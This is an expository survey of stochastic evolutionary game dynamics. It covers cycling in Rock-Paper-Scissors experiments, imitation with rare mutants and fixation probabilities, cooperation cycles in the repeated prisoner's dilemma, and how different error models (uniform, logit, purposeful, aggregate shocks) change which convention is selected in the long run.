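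The payoffs came in a stable and an unstable version. In the stable version, ties paid 36, wins 30 to 60 more, and losses 6 to 12 less. In the unstable version, ties paid 60, wins 6 to 12 more, and losses 30 to 60 less. Both have the same mixed equilibrium of 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors, at which everyone earns 48. A second unstable version reversed the order of the strategies, and so the predicted direction of the cycle. Each of the nine combinations of payoffs and conditions appeared in six of the eleven sessions.

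Under slow adjustment, the unstable games produced the predicted cycles. In one typical period, the group's average mixture went round the equilibrium ten times in three minutes. The researchers drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the mixture crossed it in each direction. Their index is 1 if every crossing is counter-clockwise and −1 if every crossing is clockwise. Under slow adjustment, the index was 1.00 in the unstable game and −0.94 in its reversed version. When players had to choose in rounds and could use only pure strategies, it was 0.68 in the unstable game and close to zero in the stable one.

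Average play was closer to the TASP than to the equilibrium in most of the unstable conditions, though the slow condition was an exception for some strategies:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, both games | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48 |
| TASP, unstable game | 24% | 31% | 45% | 51.1 |
| Unstable game, instant | 25% | 32% | 44% | 49.8 |
| Unstable game, slow | 23% | 28% | 49% | 49.1 |
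| Stable game, instant | 23% | 27% | 50% | 47.6 |
| Stable game, slow | 24% | 27% | 50% | 48.0 |

In every condition, people earned more in the unstable game than in the stable one, as the theory predicts. But the cycles were always smaller than Shapley's triangle. Cason and colleagues attribute this to imprecise best replies, which pull the population towards the middle.

The most surprising result was in the stable game, where theory predicts that cycles die out, but they only became smaller. Even in the later periods, the distance between the group's shares and the equilibrium shares stayed at about 0.10. Cason and colleagues show that cycles can persist even in a stable game if people adjust in large enough steps. The same kind of overshooting keeps the Hawks and Doves from settling. Consistent with this, the cycles were smallest when adjustment was slowest.

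The coloured triangle may have helped produce the cycles, because it showed players at every moment where the best reply was. The experiment gives good evidence that a group of people who can see their best replies will cycle as predicted, but weaker evidence that people find those replies by themselves. The researchers also ask whether the display was crucial.

Stephenson gave his attackers and defenders a simpler display, which showed only the current payoff from each of the two targets. He ran six sessions, each with ten attackers and ten defenders who played eight 40-second periods. In every version of the game, the only equilibrium has each side split evenly between the targets. The versions differ in how much players earn from choosing the same target as others on their own side, compared with what they earn from the conflict.

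| Reward for matching one's own side | Average distance from the even split | Rotation index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 0.84 |
| Weak | 0.071 | 0.86 |
| Strong | 0.226 | 0.94 |

In every version of the game, play cycled around the even split in the predicted direction, but it moved far from the split only when the reward was strong. The usual tests of evolutionary stability don't distinguish the weak reward from the strong one, because the equilibrium is unstable under both. Best-response dynamics predict a larger cycle when the reward is stronger, but they assume that people switch only to targets with a higher payoff, and the players often switched to the one with the lower payoff. A model in which players make such mistakes less often when they would lose more by them fits better. It also explains why the weak reward made no detectable difference, since it predicts that, with enough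 noise, a population with a weak reward returns to the even split.

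## Imitation with rare mutants

People who only copy each other never take up a strategy that nobody is using, whereas people who work out best replies can. A uniform population of imitators therefore stays as it is until somebody experiments. The experimenter is called a mutant in most of the literature on imitation. Every mixed population eventually becomes uniform, because copying is partly random and chance eventually eliminates all strategies but one.

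Copying also makes uniform populations much easier to overturn. If a single student adopts system A in a dormitory that uses B, best replies eliminate A within a term. Under imitation, others might copy the student one after another, even though A users earn less until there are four of them. If every such step has a positive chance, one mutant can be enough to switch the whole dormitory to A.

The resistance between any two uniform populations is then one, so all rooted trees need the same number of experiments. The trees must instead be compared by how likely a mutant is to succeed.

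### A small matrix in place of a large one

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, showed how to calculate the limit distribution in this case. For a game with K strategies, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each pair of strategies i and j, find how often a single j-mutant appears in a population where everyone uses i. This chance is roughly μᵢⱼ × ε when ε is small.
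2. Find the fixation probability ρᵢⱼ, the chance that this one mutant's strategy takes over the whole population if no further mutants appear.
3. Fill in a K × K matrix with μᵢⱼ × ρᵢⱼ in row i and column j, and set each diagonal entry so that its row adds up to 1. If a diagonal entry comes out negative, scale all the mutation chances down by the same factor, which does not change the answer.
4. Find the stationary distribution of this matrix. It gives the share of time that the full process spends in each uniform population as ε goes to zero.

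The matrix has only K rows, however large the population is.

The proof uses the process only at moments when everyone plays the same strategy. Between two such moments, a mutant strategy usually either spreads to everyone or dies out, and the chance that a second mutant arrives in the meantime goes to zero with ε. The population spends a share of time of order ε in states with two strategies, and even less in states with three or more. Payoffs in states with three or more strategies therefore do not affect the limit.

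Two simultaneous mutants must be far rarer than one, and the small matrix must have only one stationary distribution. The models of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Young fail the second condition. In these models one experiment never overturns a convention, so every ρ is zero and the small matrix cannot show which convention lasts longer.

### Rock–Paper–Scissors by takeover chances

Suppose that a single Paper mutant takes over an all-Rock population with probability 0.5, a Scissors mutant takes over all-Paper with probability 0.25, and a Rock mutant takes over all-Scissors with probability 0.1. Takeovers in the other direction never happen, and all mutants are equally common. If a mutant of the right kind appears once every 1,000 periods on average, the population spends the following time in each state on a trip round the cycle:

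| Population | Chance that the right mutant takes over | Average stay | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Rock | 0.5 | 2,000 periods | 1/8 |
| All Paper | 0.25 | 4,000 periods | 1/4 |
| All Scissors | 0.1 | 10,000 periods | 5/8 |

The population visits each state once per trip around the cycle, so it spends the most time at the strategy that is hardest to replace. The tree sums give the same answer. Each root has only one tree without an impossible takeover, and the weights of these trees are 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for Rock, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Paper and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for Scissors.

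When everybody best-replied at once, the population spent a third of its time on each strategy. Under imitation, the shares depend on both the takeover and the mutation probabilities. If Scissors players tried Rock ten times as often, the average stay in all-Scissors would fall to 1,000 periods and its share from 5/8 to 1/7. But in the dormitory, making one kind of experiment always ten times as likely could not change which convention is selected in the limit of rare experiments.

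### Where the takeover chances come from

Fudenberg and Imhof illustrate their method with the Moran process, a model from genetics. In each step one member of the population, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, reproduces. Its offspring uses the same strategy and replaces a member picked at random. When the model is applied to people, reproducing means having one's strategy copied.

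Suppose there are l mutants in a population of N, and that each mutant earns f_l and everyone else earns g_l. The number of mutants rises if a mutant reproduces and replaces a non-mutant, and falls if the opposite happens. Both events involve the same l × (N − l) possible pairs, so a fall is g_l/f_l times as likely as a rise. Let h_l be the chance of an eventual takeover from l mutants. Since h_l is the average of its values after the next change, each gain is a multiple of the one before:

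h_{l+1} − h_l = (g_l/f_l) × (h_l − h_{l−1}).

The first gain, from no mutants to one, is the fixation probability ρ itself. All N gains together must add up to 1, which gives

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} Π_{l=1}^{k} g_l/f_l).

If everyone always earns the same, each product is 1 and ρ is 1/N. A mutant that always earns 10% more than the others takes over a population of 20 with probability 0.107. This is about twice the 0.05 for a neutral mutant, but it means that even a clearly better strategy usually dies out the first time it appears.

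Fudenberg and Imhof apply the formula to a game with three strict equilibria:

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Play 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Play 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

Strategy 3 pays the most, and it is the only best reply whenever at least half the population uses it, so rare experiments would select it if people best-replied. Under imitation the answer depends on the size of the population and on who mutates:

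| Population | Mutation | All play 1 | All play 2 | All play 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Equal for all | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| 50 | Equal for all | 8.2% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| 10 | Strategy 2's users mutate 1/100 as often | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 | Strategy 2's users mutate 1/100 as often | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

A lone mutant among users of strategy 1 earns only a tenth of what they earn, which protects strategy 1 well in a group of ten. In a larger population, the whole path to a takeover matters more, and mutants replacing strategy 3 are at a disadvantage for much longer. The third row can be checked by hand. If strategy 2's users mutate a hundred times less often, the population stays in all-2 a hundred times longer on average, so the ratio 71.6 : 6.1 : 22.3 becomes 71.6 : 610 : 22.3.

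Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, worked out how a mutant's chance of taking over changes as the population size N grows, for the Moran process and a range of imitation rules. If the mutant's strategy dominates the old one, the chance stays above some fixed positive number. If the two always earn the same, it falls like 1/N. If each strategy does strictly best against itself, it shrinks exponentially with N. The exponential rates can serve as the weights of arrows in a minimum-weight tree, so in large populations imitation can be analyzed with the tree method of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, using different weights on the arrows.

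### From defection to tit-for-tat and back

The best-known application of this kind of model is to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Skyrms's two-strategy version, rare experiments selected defection unless the game was likely enough to continue. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) used three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

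Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, follow the 2005 set-up. Two players meet for ten rounds. In each round mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator 0.1. Tit-for-tat also pays a small cost for having to remember the opponent's last move. With a cost of 0.8, the totals over ten rounds are:

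| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.2 | 8.3 | 29.2 |

Always defect is the only strict equilibrium, because unconditional cooperation does slightly better than tit-for-tat when everyone else plays tit-for-tat. Yet Imhof and his co-authors found that a finite population cycles from defection to tit-for-tat, to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection.

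By the fixation formula, a single tit-for-tat mutant in a population of 100 takes over the defectors with probability 0.019. The first few tit-for-tat players earn slightly less than the defectors, but once there are about a dozen, they earn enough from each other to do better. An unconditional cooperator takes over a tit-for-tat population with probability 0.029, because it avoids the cost of remembering. A defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators with probability 0.41. When mutants appear one at a time, it therefore takes on average 51 tit-for-tat mutants to replace defectors, 35 unconditional cooperators to replace tit-for-tat players, and between two and three defectors to replace unconditional cooperators.

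*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* had already shown that a single reciprocator can be more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of defectors. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, which uses different payoffs and lets players make mistakes, a tit-for-tat mutant takes over 100 defectors with probability 0.013. The cycle there is the same, but tit-for-tat gives way for a different reason. One mistake can start a long series of retaliations that lowers the payoffs of two tit-for-tat players, while unconditional cooperators avoid such retaliation.

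We can use the small matrix to calculate shares of time from these chances. The figures below use the same payoffs per round and cost of 0.8 per match, with equal mutation chances.

| Rounds | Population | Defection | Tit-for-tat | Unconditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 38% | 52% | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 24% | 65% | 11% |
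| 100 | 100 | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 89% | 1% |

According to Imhof and his co-authors, the time average can be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat. The table suggests that this requires many rounds and a population that is neither very small nor too large for the number of rounds. With 100 rounds and 100,000 people, the population again spends more than 99.9% of the time at defection.

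To see why, suppose the number of rounds is unlimited and players care about their average payoff per round. Tit-for-tat's first-round loss and fixed cost then vanish. A single tit-for-tat player earns as much as the defectors, and two or more earn more than the defectors do. By the 2008 results, tit-for-tat's chance of taking over from defectors therefore falls only like 1/√N. Unconditional cooperators earn the same as tit-for-tat players in a tit-for-tat population, so they can take over only by luck, with a chance that falls like 1/N. Defectors take over from unconditional cooperators with a chance that hardly depends on N. On average, it therefore takes on the order of √N mutants to move the population away from defection, N to move it away from tit-for-tat, and a constant number to move it away from unconditional cooperation. Because N grows faster than √N, the time average shifts to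 tit-for-tat as N grows.

With a finite number of rounds, tit-for-tat's early loss never quite disappears. A few tit-for-tat players must survive a period in which they earn less than the defectors, and their chance of doing so shrinks exponentially in the population size N once N is large. Fudenberg and Imhof's 2008 paper proves that for any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population ends up at defection, while for a large number of rounds, defection is rare over a range of intermediate population sizes. The 2005 paper had conjectured this.

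The cooperative outcome also depends on which strategies the model includes. Bladon and colleagues discuss a fourth strategy, win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. It recovers from mistakes, and unconditional cooperators cannot spread through it by drift. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* starts from the same three-strategy model and sets out principles for choosing strategies, the first of which is that they should be unbiased and computationally equivalent.

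### How rare is rare enough

All of these shares hold in the limit as ε goes to zero. At a positive mutation rate, they are good approximations only if one mutant's strategy has usually taken over or died out before the next mutant arrives. *When the mean is not enough* (2015) gives a rule of thumb for two strategies, which is that the population is mostly uniform when the mutation rate times the population size is far below 1. For a thousand people, that means a mutation rate well below one in a thousand.

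This is not enough if the game has a stable mixture. For example, if we add 2 to every payoff in the Hawk–Dove game from the previous section so that none is negative, a Hawk earns 1 against a Hawk and 4 against a Dove, and a Dove earns 2 against a Hawk and 3 against a Dove. In a Moran process with 100 members, the small matrix predicts that the whole population plays Dove 99.4% of the time, even though a Hawk who appears among Doves earns a third more than they do and has about a one in four chance of getting established.

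The prediction is correct in the limit but fails at any ordinary mutation rate. Once Hawks are established, the population stays near an even split for about 1.7 million births on average before chance drives it back to uniformity. At a mutation rate of one in 1,000 births, the population is uniform less than 1% of the time. At one in 100,000, which satisfies the rule of thumb a thousand times over, it is uniform about a fifth of the time. The small matrix becomes a good guide only at around one in ten million. With 1,000 members instead of 100, the mutation rate would have to be below about one in 10³⁷.

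*How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) examines the same gap by comparing the true stationary distribution with the approximation from the small matrix, and it treats games with a stable mixture separately.

Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, describes the problem as one of the order of limits, which Binmore and Samuelson had noticed earlier. A Hawk–Dove population ends up with everyone playing the same strategy if the mutation rate goes to zero before the population grows, and at the mixture if the order is reversed. Binmore and Samuelson thought that letting the population grow first usually suits economics, where people experiment and make mistakes fairly often. Letting the mutation rate go to zero first may suit biology, since genetic mutations can be exceptionally rare.

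Sandholm's remedy is to add at least one committed agent for each strategy, someone who always uses it, perhaps because the choice is too minor to reconsider. A committed Hawk gives the Doves someone to copy, so the population can leave all-Dove without a mutation. For two-strategy games, he proved that both orders of limits then give the same prediction, the one from letting the population grow first. This holds even if the number of committed agents stays fixed as the population grows. The small-mutation prediction for Hawks and Doves therefore depends on there being no committed agents, which is hard to believe of a large human population.

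The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such two-strategy mixture to get stuck in, but the mutation rate still matters. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) lists it among the parameters that affect cooperation in simulations, alongside population size and the strength of selection. Bladon and colleagues studied mutation rates at which all three strategies are usually present. In an infinite population, their equations often settle at a fixed mixture. In a finite population, the random choice of who reproduces keeps pushing the population away from that mixture, and the dynamics amplify these pushes into lasting, irregular cycles between cooperation and defection. The same cycle occurs when mutants are rare, but it then consists of long periods in which the whole population plays one strategy. The small matrix gives the lengths of these periods.

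### Separate roles and fixed neighbours

*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the method to games with different roles, such as buyer and seller, by giving each role its own population. Two populations of 20, each with four strategies, have about three million joint states, but both populations are uniform in only 16 of them.

The takeover chances also become simpler. When a mutant appears among the buyers, the sellers are all doing the same thing, and they almost always continue to do so until the mutant strategy has won or vanished. Buyers meet only sellers, so the mutant's payoff advantage does not change as it spreads. If it earns r times as much as the other buyers, the sum in the Moran formula becomes a geometric series and

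ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

The paper applies this method to a signalling game in which an informed sender and a receiver have partly different interests. Such games have several equilibria, with messages ranging from uninformative to fairly precise, and the most informative equilibrium prevails in the long run. In another signalling game, the method favours the same one of two equilibria as a standard refinement, but it also gives considerable weight to states that are not equilibria, especially in small populations.

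Fudenberg and Imhof's own general theorem covers populations in which it matters who is next to whom. They use Ellison's example of an odd number of people on a ring, each best-replying to two neighbours in a game with two conventions. The theorem applies because in a coordination game on a ring nobody switches to a strategy that neither neighbour uses. If strategy A is risk dominant, anyone with one neighbour of each kind prefers A, so a single A-user among B-users can convert the whole ring, while no A-user switches when a single B-user appears. The small matrix therefore has a positive chance of moving from B to A and none of moving back, so all the weight falls on A.

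McAvoy's *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (2015) gives a different proof of the 2006 theorem. His version also allows processes that never return to some states after leaving them, provided that the stationary distribution is still unique. An example is a process in which people can abandon a craft but would never reinvent it.

### Checking for a mixture in the centipede game

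Researchers still use the method routinely. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, apply it to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. Perfectly rational players would stop at the first opportunity, but people in experiments rarely do. Each strategy in the model is a way of reasoning. Some players stop at once, some aim for their highest possible payoff without considering the other player, and some reason a few steps ahead with errors that may be neutral, hopeful or pessimistic.

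In a diagram of the small matrix, an arrow runs from one uniform population to another wherever a mutant's takeover chance is above the neutral 1/N. With errors fitted to earlier experimental data and weak selection, every uniform population has at least one arrow leading out of it. The population spends about 80% of the time in a cycle among the three most common strategies: one step of hopeful reasoning, one step of neutral reasoning, and no reasoning. The strategy of stopping at once never takes over.

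The arrow between hopeful reasoning and no reasoning points both ways, so each can invade the other. This suggests a stable mixture, where the small matrix can fail. Saponara and colleagues checked with the replicator dynamics, which led to a stable mixture of 60% hopeful reasoners and 40% non-reasoners. They then used the full chain for these two strategies, including mutations, and the coexistence persisted. Two-way arrows take no extra work to spot, and whenever one appears, the small matrix's time shares need a check of this kind.

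## Which kind of experimentation to assume

Counting experiments works because every experiment is about equally unlikely, whatever the population is doing. As in the dormitory, fixed differences in the rate do not change which outcome the count selects when people play best replies. Suppose the twenty hunters of the stag hunt depart from their plans a hundred times less often when stag is the best reply than when hare is. With ε at 0.1, they then spend about 2% of their time hunting stag, instead of practically none. With ε at 0.05, the share falls to about 0.001%.

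Bergin and Lipman asked what happens if the gap between the rates widens as experiments become rarer.

### How to make any convention win

Suppose the hunters depart from their plans at rate ε when hare is the best reply, and at rate ε⁴ when stag is. Upsetting the hare convention still takes 16 simultaneous departures, with a probability of order ε¹⁶. Upsetting the stag convention takes only 5, but each has probability ε⁴, so the probability of all 5 is of order ε²⁰. The stag convention is now harder to upset, and with ε at 0.1 the hunters spend about 99.95% of their time in states where stag is the best reply.

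The lower rate has to apply whenever stag is the best reply, not only when all twenty hunt stag. Otherwise a single departure, with probability of order ε⁴, would leave 19 stag hunters, and five departures at the ordinary rate the next day would end the stag convention. The two steps together would have probability of order ε⁹, and hare would again be the long-run outcome.

The long-run outcome switches from one convention to the other at an exponent of 16/5 = 3.2, or 3 in a large population. At exactly 3.2, upsetting either convention has a probability of order ε¹⁶, so the split of time between them depends on the constants multiplying ε¹⁶. If the rate on stag's side is β × ε^3.2, the hunters divide their time equally when β is about 0.79, and any other division can be produced by some other value of β.

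Bergin and Lipman's theorem covers any process with finitely many states and almost any way of adding errors. Errors must be able to eventually take the population from any state to any other, the process must change continuously with the error rates, and the chances of leaving a state must depend only on the error rate in that state. Then, for every stationary distribution of the process without errors, some way of letting the error rates go to zero makes the long-run distribution converge to it.

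With two conventions, one can see why by holding the rate on hare's side fixed and lowering the rate on stag's side. As that rate approaches zero, the population gets stuck on stag's side. Its share of time there changes continuously and approaches one, so it passes through every value in between. For more than two recurrent classes, Bergin and Lipman need a fixed-point theorem to show that every division of time occurs.

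The theorem applies to cycles too. Suitable rates could select the resting point of the Hawks and Doves over their flip-flop, for example.

Bergin and Lipman give several reasons why rates might differ. In one of their examples, everybody earns 8 in one convention and 6 in the other, and uniform errors select the convention that pays 6. People who earn 8 already have the highest payoff in the game, so they have little reason to experiment, while people who earn 6 might experiment in the hope of earning more. In a large population, an exponent above 3/2 in the better convention is enough to reverse the prediction. If errors are miscalculations, they may be more common in complicated situations. People may also experiment less in a state they know well, and Bergin and Lipman cite a result of Blume's in which this alone leads to many possible long-run outcomes.

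They argued that without a theory of why people err, nobody can rule out these patterns or justify assuming that all rates shrink together. They did not claim that any of the patterns is the right one.

### Mistakes that cost something

The best-known theory of errors is logit choice, which Blume brought into this field from psychology and economics. A person who reconsiders picks each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/η), where η is a noise level corresponding to ε. When η is small, the chance of choosing a strategy that pays d less than the best one is about e^(−d/η). Such a choice therefore adds d to the resistance of a route, whereas a uniform error adds 1.

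Suppose that hunters in a large population reconsider one at a time. When everyone hunts hare, the first person to switch to stag loses 3, and the loss shrinks steadily to zero as the share hunting stag rises to three quarters. The average loss is 1.5, so the total loss divided by the population size is 1.5 × 3/4 = 9/8. When everyone hunts stag, the first person to switch to hare loses 1, and the loss shrinks steadily to zero by the time a quarter have switched, which gives 0.5 × 1/4 = 1/8. The escape costs therefore favour hare by 9 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 under uniform errors.

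Letting error rates differ from state to state can strengthen the original prediction. Stag hunters earn more than hare hunters, but a stag hunter loses less by deviating alone. The argument that people rarely experiment in a good convention applies only if they respond to how well they are doing, whereas logit players respond to how much they would lose by experimenting.

Logit and uniform errors can lead to different long-run outcomes when payoffs are not linear in the number of users. In the variant of the stag hunt from Sandholm's lecture notes, hunting hare gives a payoff of 2 and hunting stag gives 7x², where x is the share of people who hunt stag. The table also includes probit choice, in which people misjudge each payoff by a normally distributed amount. An error that lowers the payoff by d then has weight d²/4, which makes serious mistakes even rarer.

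| Error rule | Weight of an error that costs d | Cost of leaving hare | Cost of leaving stag | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | Hare |
| Logit | d | 0.71 | 1.05 | Stag |
| Probit | d²/4 | 0.29 | 0.83 | Stag |

With uniform errors, the long-run outcome is hare, as before. But once most people hunt stag, switching to hare lowers a player's payoff by up to 5, and logit and probit players hardly ever make such a mistake.

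### When the error rules agree

Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, worked out when different experimentation rules can select different conventions. He considered all rules under which people usually play a best reply and a mistake that loses more payoff is never more likely than one that loses less. For every amount a, one compares the fraction of possible population shares at which each strategy earns at least a more than the other. If one strategy's fraction is at least as large for every a, its convention is stochastically stable under every such rule. If neither strategy meets this condition, some rules select one convention and some the other.

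In the ordinary stag hunt, hare pays at least 1 more than stag in half of all states, while stag pays at least 1 more than hare only when everybody hunts stag. The comparison also favors hare for every other payoff difference, so all the rules select hare. In the variant, hare pays more in 53% of states, but stag pays over 2 more than hare in 24% of states and hare never pays over 2 more than stag, so the rules can select different strategies.

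When people meet in random pairs, payoffs are linear in the share of people playing each strategy, and Sandholm's condition reduces to risk dominance. Blume had already proved that noisy best replies select the risk dominant convention in such games. The main reply to Bergin and Lipman for two-strategy games is that this result holds however much error rates differ between states, provided that they depend only on the payoff gap, and in the same way for both strategies. Sandholm also proved that with noisy best replies it makes no difference whether the noise vanishes first or the population grows first, although the order does matter when people imitate.

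Ille, in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, adapts Young's model so that people who could lose more by breaking a convention make fewer errors and look at more of the past. In a single population with a symmetric game, both changes strengthen the risk dominant convention. The same changes can alter the prediction when there are two kinds of player with different payoffs. Ille also doubts that errors always become rare, since people with almost nothing to lose may keep experimenting. A convention then forms only if its basin is large enough, and if the two basins are about the same size, the population can stay near a mixture indefinitely.

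A real population probably contains several kinds of people. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) uses a theorem that Peski published in 2010 to show when this mix does no harm. The theorem compares each state of the stag hunt with its mirror image, in which everyone has swapped strategies. For example, a person who switches loses 3 when everyone hunts hare, but only 1 in the mirror image, when everyone hunts stag. A rule is "asymmetric" towards hare if switches to hare are always at least as likely as the mirror-image switches to stag, and remain so when more of the others hunt hare. Peski proved that all-hare is then stochastically stable, though other states may be as well. The theorem applies to uniform errors on any network of neighbours, which settled a long-open question.

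Newton proved that combining asymmetric rules produces another asymmetric rule, provided they all favour the same convention. One person can switch between such rules from day to day, different people can follow different ones, and they can move together or separately. But some plausible rules favour the other convention. A hunter who cared only about the partner's payoff would favour stag, because joining a stag hunter raises the partner's payoff from 0 to 4, while a hare hunter earns 3 regardless. The theorem does not apply to a population that mixes such altruists with self-interested hunters.

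### Players who like or dislike risk

Risk attitudes change players' best replies, so they can alter the outcome even if the errors stay the same. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) models players who value an uncertain payoff R at (1/β) × ln(average of e^(βR)). This becomes the ordinary average as β approaches zero. A player with a positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes and so likes risk, while a player with a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones.

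Their main result concerns two-strategy games in which one convention has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, like stag and hare. Rare errors select the higher-payoff convention when β is above a single cutoff and the safer one when β is below it. The cutoff exists under both uniform and logit errors, but its value can differ between the two.

In the stag hunt with uniform errors, stag is the long-run outcome in a large population if it is the best reply when half the others hunt it. This means that people must prefer an even chance of 4 or nothing to a certain 3, which requires β above about 0.61. Under logit errors, β has to exceed about 0.90, and a person with that β values the same gamble at 3.26. The logit cutoff is higher because logit errors depend on how much is at stake in every state, not only on which strategy is better when half the others hunt stag.

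Risk attitudes make no difference when one convention has at least as high a payoff as the other and at least as good a worst case, and is strictly better on one of the two. System A in the dormitory is an example, because its payoff is higher than B's when players match and no lower when they don't. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that such a convention is stochastically stable for every β in a large enough population, under both kinds of error.

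### Errors with a purpose

People who dislike a convention may break it deliberately. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) models a rich group and a poor group. Each can follow an equal or an unequal convention, and both get nothing if they follow different ones. The paper's examples include sharecropping contracts and segregated bus seating in the American South.

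Suppose the unequal convention gives a poor person 1 and a rich person 4, and the equal one gives each of them 3. The unequal convention has a lower total payoff. It is also not risk dominant, because risk dominance in a game with two roles depends on the product of the two payoffs, which is 4 for the unequal convention and 9 for the equal one. A poor person does better by switching to the equal convention once more than a quarter of the rich have switched, and a rich person does better by switching once more than four sevenths of the poor have.

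Under uniform errors, leaving the unequal convention therefore takes the fewest mistakes when the rich make them, although they lose from the change. Hwang and colleagues find this implausible because the disadvantaged have usually driven such changes in history. They instead assume that errors are at least partly purposeful. In the extreme case, people depart from a convention only if their own side would prefer the other one. The table gives the smallest number of departures when people reconsider one at a time.

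| Errors | Rich | Poor | To upset the unequal convention | To upset the equal convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 100 | 26 of the rich | 43 of the poor |
| Purposeful | 100 | 100 | 58 of the poor | 76 of the rich |
| Purposeful | 100 | 200 | 115 of the poor | 76 of the rich |

In the last row, the unequal convention is the long-run outcome. With these payoffs, this happens once there are about 1.3 poor people for every rich one. Being more numerous hurts the poor because, if each decides independently, four sevenths of them are less likely to defy the convention at the same time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an unequal and inefficient convention can last for a very long time without support from laws or organised elites.

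The handicap depends on the assumption that acts of defiance are independent. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real ones are probably correlated to some degree, and correlation can make size matter much less.

### Shocks that hit everyone at once

If 100 stag hunters each depart from the plan one day in ten, independently of each other, the 25 departures needed to upset the stag convention happen on the same day about once in 76,000 days. With 1,000 hunters, 250 must depart together, and the chance of that on any given day is below 1 in 10⁴⁰. But if, on one day in 1,000, a shock to the whole population makes half the hunters do the opposite of what they had planned, the stag convention falls about once in 1,000 days in a group of any size. The hare convention survives such a shock because about three quarters of the hunters must depart to upset it. When shocks are common to everyone,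 counting individual errors no longer helps, and one has to know how often large shocks occur.

The shocks in Foster and Young's original model also act on the whole population. Foster and Young computed the stochastically stable set with potential theory instead of by counting errors. They published a correction in 1997, which is worth consulting when using the paper's formulas.

Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris also studied aggregate shocks in 1992, and in their model a population can settle permanently on one strategy. The shocks affect the growth rate of each strategy. A good season for stag hunting raises the number of stag hunters by some percentage, so it adds very few when there are few to begin with.

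The logarithm of the ratio of stag hunters to hare hunters shows why this leads to lock-in. Shocks move it up and down by amounts that do not depend on its current value. The payoffs push it up when more than three quarters of the population hunt stag, and down when fewer do. Near the stag convention it drifts up by about 1 per unit of time, and near the hare convention it drifts down by about 3. Because this drift is steady, it eventually outweighs the shocks, and the log ratio stops returning to the middle.

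The outcome therefore depends on chance and on the starting point. If the growth of each strategy has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability that stag hunting takes over permanently is the cube of its starting share, which is 12.5% from an even split and 73% from a start with 90% stag hunters. The shocks never stop, but they cannot bring back a strategy that has almost disappeared. A small, steady inflow of people who try each strategy makes a return possible, much as individual experiments do.

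### How people err in the laboratory

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, tested the theories of error against each other. They recruited 240 students in Hong Kong for twelve sessions of twenty people. In each of 200 rounds, everyone chose action a or b, and earned more when more of the others chose the same action. Group A preferred to match on a, and group B on b. In the first version, the eleven people in group A could earn up to 57 points by choosing a and 43 by choosing b, while the nine people in group B could earn up to 33 by choosing a and 67 by choosing b. After each round, people saw how many had chosen each action and what they had earned themselves.

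More than 92% of choices were best replies to the previous round. The remaining choices were enough to move the population from one equilibrium's basin to another's at least five times in every session, and 27 times in the most volatile one. How often people deviated depended strongly on whose favourite the best reply was:

| Version (group sizes) | Group | Deviations when the best reply is the group's own favourite | Deviations when it is the other group's favourite |
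|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (11 and 9) | A | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| | B | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| 2 (12 and 8) | A | 1.4% | 78.6% |
| | B | 4.8% | 18.4% |
| 3 (15 and 5) | A | 6.5% | 12.6% |
| | B | 1.5% | 34.8% |

The 78.6% figure is probably based on few choices, since play in the second version converged on group A's favourite. But all six rows show the same direction of effect, which supports Hwang and colleagues' idea of purposeful errors. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated to show others they were unhappy with the current state.

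The errors were also not independent over time. Players who had just deviated did so again about half the time, while those who had just played a best reply deviated only 3 to 4% of the time. Deviations became rarer as the session went on.

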